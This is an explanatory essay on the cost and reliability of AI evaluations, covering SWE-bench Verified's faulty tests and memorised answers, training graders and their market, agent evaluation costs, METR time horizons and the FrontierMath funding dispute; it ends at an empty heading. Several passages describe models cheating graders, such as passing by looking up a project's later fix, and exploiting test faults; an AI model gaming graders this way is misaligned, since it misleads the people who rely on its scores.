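Until early 2026, people could check how well a model wrote code by looking up its score on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real programming problems. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023, and OpenAI created the Verified version a year later by paying developers to screen out faulty tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 because many of the tests rejected correct code and some of the answers had appeared in models' training data. By then, AI developers were paying large sums for similar tasks and graders to use in training their models.

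### How SWE-bench grades a code change

Each task is based on a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A programmer had fixed the problem with a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. The pull request also contained tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

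The model receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests. After the model edits the code, the grader runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the model solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the model broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

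This made the benchmark cheap to build, because the projects' programmers had already written the graders. But they had written each test to check one particular fix, not every fix that might have worked. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user asks why a function ignores a setting called "copy". The programmers decided to phase the setting out, and the test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose. They had discussed it in the pull request, which the model can't see.

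### The screening in 2024

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as one sign of how well models could act on their own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities. A grader that rejected correct work would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, many for both. Counting tasks with other serious faults, OpenAI removed 68.3%. That left about 540 tasks, from which it chose 500.

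The rule was deliberately strict. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, a panel of three would throw out 27% of them. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2% on the 500 tasks that remained. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

SWE-bench Verified was a large investment in measurement. A leading developer organised about 5,100 expert reviews of a public benchmark and released both the tasks and the ratings for free.

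### The faults that remained

By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention and a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

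One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user asked for the diagrams to reflect type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer put part of the fix in a new function called "get_annotation", and the test file imports that function by name. If a model fixes the diagrams correctly but calls its function "read_type_hint", the import fails before any test in the file runs, and the grader records a failure.

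OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The research group Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had approved every fix. But a maintainer who approves a fix isn't checking whether its tests would accept a different correct one.

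If the other 418 tasks were sound and no model could fairly pass the faulty ones, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best model was already within three points of that. A score above 83.6% would be stronger evidence of lucky guesses or memorised answers than of better programming.

### How OpenAI showed exposure in training

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A human developer might also know that from the release notes, but the knowledge let the model pass a faulty test.

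To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw details of the solution from GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Because GPT-5 could have given the answer away in its questions, an AI judge checked the most serious cases for leaks. All three models reproduced solutions or descriptions they could hardly have guessed. Claude, for example, quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

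This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also wrote that models that had seen the tasks were more likely to pass, but it did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added to the model's score.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, *SWE-Bench Pro*, built by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Scale chose code with restrictive licences to discourage training on the tasks, and had human experts write clearer requirements. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it retracted its recommendation.

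A model that scores 80.3% on such a benchmark must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, so broken graders can raise a score as well as lower it. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, human reviewers chose weak tests more often than any other fault.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Even a sound test suite checks only whether code works. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half. METR points out that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so this does not show that they were incapable of doing better.

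Cognition's FrontierCode, which uses the maintainer's decision as its standard, also addresses the fault in the pylint task. Lu and colleagues explain that an AI model can adapt the tests to the names and wording in the agent's solution before the grader runs them. Maintainers then set "blockers", faults that would make them reject a change, and any solution with a blocker scores zero.

One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, for example, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker.

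Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with 55% more projects and 43% more blockers. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers often found cases that the merged code didn't handle, and an automated check found a security hole in one project. Code that a maintainer approved is evidently a poor reference solution, even when the maintainer's judgement is the standard.

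FrontierCode 2.0 separates models better than version 1.1. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest. Wider gaps don't prove that the test measures the right thing, though. Lu and colleagues reported that FrontierCode had 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the tasks are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the earlier version "Not enough info".

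### Who pays for upkeep

The SWE-bench team helped with the 2024 screening and still publishes the benchmark's leaderboards, but the news on its website is mostly about new projects, including SWE-smith, CodeClash and ProgramBench. We would expect this from researchers who get credit for new work but little for repairs.

Organisations that use the scores have had to do much of the upkeep. Epoch AI runs the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own computers. It upgraded its testing software in February 2026, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI paid for two rounds of expert review, but in the 18 months between them developers kept quoting scores that included the 82 faulty tasks.

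Repairing those 82 would have taken a modest amount of work, but OpenAI's decision to abandon the benchmark still makes sense because repairs could not remove the answers models had already memorized. Maintaining a public benchmark therefore eventually requires paying for a replacement.

Some customers now build their own benchmarks. The data company Snowflake built one to find which coding agents worked best on its own code, which is mostly Java and C++. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes this private test, which uses 65 changes that the company's engineers had already merged. Scripts build everything except the task descriptions, so Snowflake can keep adding tasks as its code changes. It may need to add more soon, since the best agent solved 62 of the 65 in at least one of three attempts. Snowflake's spending helps it choose tools and improve its own coding agent,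 but doesn't support the public benchmarks.

AI has also made checking cheaper. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the same 286 tasks and judged 249 broken, so the cheaper method was useful but too lenient. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so nobody knows how many broken ones it missed.

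### The grader as a source of reward

Graders can also be used to train models. A reinforcement learning environment consists of a set of tasks, a grader, and a setting where the model can act, such as a code project or a copy of a shopping site. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and software adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

In a common training method, the model attempts the same task many times and the software compares each score with the average. If 8 of 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.125. Each pass is 0.875 above average and each failure 0.125 below, so training strengthens whatever the eight passing attempts had in common. If all 64 pass or all fail, the model learns nothing because no score differs from the average.

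In training, a test that a model can cheat is worse than one that rejects every correct solution. Rejecting every correct solution wastes computing power but teaches the model nothing false. If one attempt in 64 passes by looking up the real fix in the project's later history, however, training strengthens that behaviour.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more for good tasks because bad ones waste expensive computing. It assumes that each use of a task involves 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) each, which cost $480 at $15 per million tokens. Using the task five times would cost $2,400, so a developer that saved a few hundred dollars by buying a bad task would lose more in wasted computing. Mechanize sells such tasks, and its token figure is a projection. If attempts were a tenth as long, the computing would cost $240 and the argument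 would be much weaker.

### What developers spend

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most of those who discussed prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000, while contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. One interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts a copy of a simple website at about $20,000.

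Estimates of total spending are large but uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In 2026, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the leading developers' data budgets to exceed $10 billion that year, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of their discussion. Those budgets cover more than graders. Barber and Denain note that computing still costs far more than environments, with OpenAI's research computing projected at about $19 billion in 2026.

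Suppliers' revenue is firmer evidence than plans. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a report that Mercor's annualised revenue had risen from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September. Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, based on financial documents they saw, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor's contractors receive 60–70% of what customers pay.

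Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has nearly $1 billion in annualised revenue from AI training. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe Handshake and Mercor's business as hiring lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. The revenue also pays for other work, such as writing example answers, and neither company publishes the share that goes to graders.

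That share has probably grown. A product head at Scale AI said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Mercor moved in the same direction in July 2026, when it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

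Spending has grown in China too. American suppliers sell roughly $500 million worth of data to Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on data companies, reports that UniPat, a supplier less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation.

### Does the money follow training?

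These sums show that AI companies will pay for graders, but they may favour graders that improve a model and neglect those that only measure it. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't account for the size of the orders.

Prices give some support to the narrower claim. At $200 to $2,000 per task, 500 new tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million, about as much as one quarter's contract with a single supplier. The industry could easily have afforded to replace SWE-bench Verified sooner.

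But a benchmark task may cost more to make than a training task. Each FrontierCode task took 40 hours or more of work, which would cost at least $4,440 at the $111 an hour that Mercor's experts average. That is more than double the top of the usual range for training tasks. Cognition hasn't disclosed what it paid, but it put more care into each task than most buyers of training data pay for.

Much of the difference in total spending between training and evaluation comes from the number of tasks each needs. Developers may discard a training task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so they constantly need new ones, while a benchmark of 150 tasks can compare dozens of models. They would therefore spend far more on training tasks even if they valued measurement just as highly.

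Buyers of training graders also care about accuracy. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as a key sign of quality, and one founder said that achieving it took many rounds of revision. Some Chinese developers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and 硅星人Pro reports that they have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

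I think the better explanation is that companies pay for a grader's accuracy when its errors soon cost them something.

A bad training grader makes the model worse, and the developer can detect that by testing the model. The only effect of a bad benchmark may be to make the developer's model look better than it is, and every rival's model is scored on the same faulty benchmark. OpenAI's audits also fit this explanation, because the company uses coding scores in its own safety and release decisions.

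### What a training grader lacks as a measuring instrument

A model's score on tasks it has trained on is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Scale's product head told Kantrowitz that what a model learns through reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar situations only to a limited degree. A model that has mastered a copy of one travel site may therefore struggle with a different site.

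Developers also choose training tasks to suit the current model. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2–3% of the time, and developers drop tasks as they become easy. The model's average score will therefore stay somewhere in the middle however much the model improves. A benchmark, by contrast, has to keep its tasks fixed so that people can compare this year's models with last year's.

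A grader can also be useful for training despite errors that would ruin a measurement. Suppose a grader rejects half of all correct answers at random and never accepts a wrong one. Every answer it accepts is correct, so the model still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. But when used to measure performance, the same grader would give a model that is right 60% of the time a score of 30%. If it rejected correct answers in one model's style more often than in another's, it could also rank the two models in the wrong order.

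A developer that buys exclusive rights to an environment, at four or five times the price of shared rights, has no reason to let outsiders compare other models on the same tasks. The range of subjects is also narrow. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for work that is valuable and quantifiable, such as filing expense reports. That leaves little demand for graders of privacy or bias, which developers' release reports also tend to neglect.

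### Spillover into public tests

Some of the money also funds public benchmarks. Scale, which makes its money from training data, built and maintains SWE-Bench Pro and a later set of coding tests, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. In July 2026 it raised the step limit for newer models on one of these from 250 to 500, to give those models more room to explore. A supplier presumably gains from showing developers that it can write hard tasks, but the faults in SWE-Bench Pro show that this incentive doesn't guarantee good graders.

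Developers also train models on benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks less useful as tests. A model trained on a benchmark, or on close copies of its tasks, can score higher without a matching improvement in everyday work. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public collection of environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. 硅星人Pro relays reports that some Chinese buyers purchase questions to climb the rankings.

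The market for training graders could attract people to evaluation work or draw them away from it. A researcher at a newer AI company told Barber and Denain that the people best at building training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks that others use. Demand from suppliers and developers should raise the pay of anyone with that skill, and may persuade more people to learn it. But this demand also gives an academic who has just published a good benchmark a well-paid alternative to maintaining it.

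## The cost of running evaluations, from HELM to AI agents

Each run of a model on a benchmark costs money, on top of the cost of building and repairing the benchmark. The cost of a run hardly mattered for older language benchmarks. Weidinger and colleagues point out that anyone could download SQuAD, a set of reading questions, or the GLUE language tests to a laptop and finish a run within a few hours.

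HELM, the Stanford benchmark, was far larger. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models on 42 sets of tasks, which took 17.4 million queries. Access to commercial models cost $38,001, and running the models with downloadable weights took about 19,500 hours on A100s, a type of AI chip. The bill would have been higher if Anthropic and Microsoft had charged for their models.

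The money spent on HELM made it possible to compare models. Previously, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core task sets, and Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96% and tested every model under the same conditions.

Much of that computing was unnecessary for ranking the models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts HELM's total cost, including chips, at roughly $100,000. It also cites a study by Perlitz and colleagues, who got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. The ranking alone could therefore have cost $500 to $1,000. But HELM was also meant to find weaknesses that a ranking hides. One model from Microsoft and Nvidia fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories when the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding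 typos. A smaller test designed to preserve the ranking could easily miss a drop like this.

Tests that require a single written answer are still affordable. *MedHELM* (2025) estimates that running nine models on 35 medical benchmarks costs at most $11,739, or about $1,300 per model, including the fees for AI judges. Costs rise when developers test a model repeatedly during training. The Pythia project released 2,464 snapshots of its models from different stages of training, and for small models, testing every snapshot can cost more than the training did. HELM itself entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

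### The price of testing an agent

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by AI agents at tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The attempts covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per attempt. Based on Hugging Face's total for HELM, a HELM query cost about 0.6 cents, roughly 1/300 as much as an agent attempt.

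Agents cost more to evaluate because they work in many steps, and at each step the model usually has to read the whole record so far. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2.55 million over all 50 steps. The reading alone would cost $38 at the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.1, or 26 cents at the $0.10 per million that Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Discounts for text that the model has recently read can reduce both figures.

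The table gives Hugging Face's estimates for one evaluation of one model or agent. The ranges come from differences in the model, the scaffold and the number of tokens allowed.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer-service tasks for an airline | $0.31–$180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing results from 45 papers | $2–$510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 coding tasks | $4–$1,600 |
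| GAIA | Tasks for a general assistant | $7.80–$2,829 |
| The Well | Training one new design of physics model on 16 datasets | about $2,400 |
| MLE-bench | One attempt at each of 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers from scratch | about $9,500 |

Some of this spending is wasteful. On a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and Stroebl found that letting a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most runs. A leaderboard that shows scores without costs gives developers no reason to economise. However, an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to try several scaffolds, including expensive ones that turn out to be no better.

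Graders can be expensive to run too. PaperBench marks each replication against a rubric, with 8,316 criteria across the 20 papers. Using OpenAI's small o3-mini model as the judge costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 in all, compared with about $8,000 for the agent's attempts. With the larger o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice the cost of the attempts. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI also made a cheaper version that doesn't run the code, and so can't show whether the replication gets the right results.

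Evaluators have had less success in shrinking agent tests than they had with HELM. One method keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%, since a task that every agent passes or fails doesn't help to rank them. This cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The savings are smaller than HELM's because each remaining task still needs a long series of steps, and results can vary between attempts. The Well is even harder to shrink, since evaluating a new design means training it 80 times.

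### How many tasks a two-point difference takes

Developers often announce that a new model beats a rival by a point or two. Suppose the rival truly succeeds on 49% of a large population of tasks and the new model on 51%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of finding a difference between two models that are equally good. If each model attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number that each must attempt is

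n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detection. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance, and is about 0.5 for two models near 50%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 tasks per model. At an illustrative $2 per attempt, each model would cost $19,600 to test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged 268 attempts per pairing of a model with a benchmark.

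The formula squares the gap, so detecting one half as large takes four times as many tasks, and small benchmarks can detect only large gaps. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the same method reliably detects a gap of about 9 points. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 13 points. This is only a rough guide to the precision of METR's figures, because METR fits a curve to its results instead of comparing raw success rates.

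Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number considerably, because neither can then benefit from an easier sample. Tasks that both models pass or both fail are no evidence of which is better, so what matters is d, the share of tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the models' results differ on 20% of tasks, the evaluator needs about 3,900 tasks, which cost $7,800 per model. If they differ on 10%, about 1,950 are enough. If the results are unrelated, they will differ on about half the tasks, and the number needed goes back up to 9,800.

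Testing both models on the same tasks often saves less with agents, because an agent may fail a task it passed an hour earlier. In the extreme case, where both models have an even chance of passing every task, they will disagree on half the tasks purely by luck, and using the same tasks saves nothing. An evaluator can reduce this noise by averaging each model's results over several attempts at each task, but must pay for the extra attempts.

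Repeated attempts also show whether an agent is reliable. Hugging Face cites a TAU-bench result in which performance dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 1.7% of tasks. So it did some tasks dependably and passed others partly by luck, but you can't tell this from the 60% score alone. Running every test in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

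Many decisions require less testing. If one agent succeeds on 20% of tasks and another on 60%, the unpaired formula gives about 20 tasks per agent, or $80 in total. Rare failures are more expensive to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would cost $6,000 at the same price per attempt.

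Running more attempts does not fix a flawed test, however. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original TAU-bench airline tasks, and more attempts would only have given a more precise estimate of a misleading score. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

### Who can afford it

A leading developer can easily afford these evaluations. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, so even a $320,000 evaluation would add less than 1%. If such a company runs too few evaluations, cost is unlikely to be the reason.

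Universities and other outsiders have much smaller budgets than AI developers. Testing six models on PaperBench three times each would cost about $171,000, and few academic groups have that much for one experiment. The expense makes it harder to check developers' claims independently. It is also a practical reason to invest in shared testing, as academics have urged.

Hugging Face argues that the cheapest remedy is for evaluators to share full records of their runs, because developers, academics and auditors keep paying for the same tests. Kapoor and Stroebl have published theirs, which come to 2.5 billion tokens. The article promotes its contributors' own format for sharing results and gives no count of duplicated runs. The *Evaluation Cards* database showed that published results seldom overlap. If duplication is common, most of it must therefore be in private runs, which the people paying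 for them may be least willing to share.

Time and access to models can also limit evaluations. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), outside testers say they sometimes get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one access point with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. A group that could pay for 9,800 attempts may therefore be unable to make them in time.

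### Undisclosed flaws and human baselines

Some tests need expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said that he would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted a task. A flaw also stops being a fair test of discovery once somebody publishes it.

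Human time is a more common expense. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes half the tasks that take skilled people two hours. To find the horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually passes, and it needs to know how long people take on them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. As models improved, there were too few difficult tasks left. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

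METR has since added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months.

The cost of human comparisons rises with the horizon. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, one attempt at a one-hour task costs $150, and one at a 27-hour task costs $4,050. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $45,000 for the short tasks and $1.2 million for the long ones. If half the attempts failed, each successful one would cost twice as much. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. If that continued, a task at the limit of the best models' ability would take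 a skilled person nearly seven weeks by late 2027, and a single attempt would cost about $40,000.

Suitable experts also become harder to find. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Measuring how far models are from the best human work would then require better experts, who presumably charge more and have less time.

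Evaluators can save money on baselines if they accept less accurate results. METR measures a task's length as the average time of successful human attempts, and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the results to allow for these limitations. Accounting for failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Imperfect baselines may therefore be good enough for tracking the trend, but not for measuring exactly what a model can do. The post could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

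METR also drew human comparisons from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which cost far less than hiring people to repeat the work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for every 1% gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The AI runs were more expensive. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 per run, and the apparent gains of two of the six models still turned out to be noise.

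Higher standards of reliability require more tasks as well as more attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it doesn't report the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. The tasks would have to be very short, which would make it harder to design them and to get dependable human completion times.

### Handing the work to AI

The obvious way to save human time is to give more of the work to AI. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tried this with safety research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

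Researchers could already measure all ten failures, so an agent could propose a fix, see how much the measured failure fell and try again without a person judging every idea. The result is strong evidence that AI can do research cheaply once a good test exists, but not that AI can design the test. If anything, it makes good tests more valuable, because many agents can now use each one. Agents can also exploit a test's faults, as models trained against graders have done.

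METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff were judging by their own needs, so another organisation might have found some of the designs useful. But designs that no evaluator can use don't save money, even if they cost little to produce.

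*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark of a related kind of judgement, in which models choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random choice. The small sample gives the model's score a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the evidence that it did worse than humans is much stronger than the evidence that it did better than chance. The score was also the highest of several models', so luck is more likely to have raised it.

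Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Small differences between these scores mean little, for the same reason, but the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement is improving along with coding. A test with an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss would need about 190 pairs labelled by experts, roughly twice as many as TASTE has.

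## FrontierMath and embedded evaluators, paid for by the developer

AI developers can afford expensive evaluations more easily than anyone else, so outside testers often have to decide whether to take their money. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, accepted developer funding to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay for a more ambitious project in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Developer funding got both projects started but also gave people a reason to doubt the results.

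### Who owned the problems

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned all of them and could see most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

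Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its sponsor. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so, which Epoch had requested before the announcement. OpenAI gave permission only in time for 20 December, when it presented its o3 model with a record score of about 25%. Epoch then named OpenAI in its paper but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them until January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, had drawn attention to the arrangement.

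Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying. In a reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had limited what Epoch could say, and that Epoch should have insisted on being open with contributors. But in its full statement, Epoch admitted that the contract never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. Any mathematician who would have refused to help a developer lost that choice because Epoch communicated poorly.

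### Training on the test, biased design and lost trust

The suspicion that OpenAI trained its models on FrontierMath is based only on its opportunity to do so. The company had most of the answers, and its promise not to train on them was a verbal agreement, which outsiders cannot inspect. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used the data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. If true, this rules out both training on the data and another way a developer can benefit from owning a test, which is to try several versions of a model on it and keep the one that scores best, as companies did on Chatbot Arena.

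Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that this set already existed. *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it did not yet exist, so Epoch could not have used it to check o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

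A holdout of 50 problems is a coarse check. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 25% on both the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI can see and the 50 whose answers it can't. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. A gap of up to about 13 points could therefore easily be due to chance. The check would expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but probably not one that had gained five points because its developers knew the problems well.

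There is even less evidence that OpenAI biased the design. It contributed technical expertise and could have used this to favour problems that suited its models, but nothing in Epoch's account suggests that it did. In the posts that bruce collected, Glazer remarks that some of the problems are only about as hard as those in the International Mathematical Olympiad. This makes a score of 25% less impressive than the benchmark's name implies, but easier problems help every strong model. The terms of ownership were a clearer source of unfairness, because OpenAI could study the problems that its models failed, while its rivals could not see them without its permission.

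People lost trust, though nobody measured how much. Epoch acknowledged concerns among contributors, researchers and the public, and contacted the mathematicians individually. It could have prevented most of this harm by naming the sponsor at the start, but that would not have reduced OpenAI's opportunity to train on the problems.

### FrontierMath since 2025

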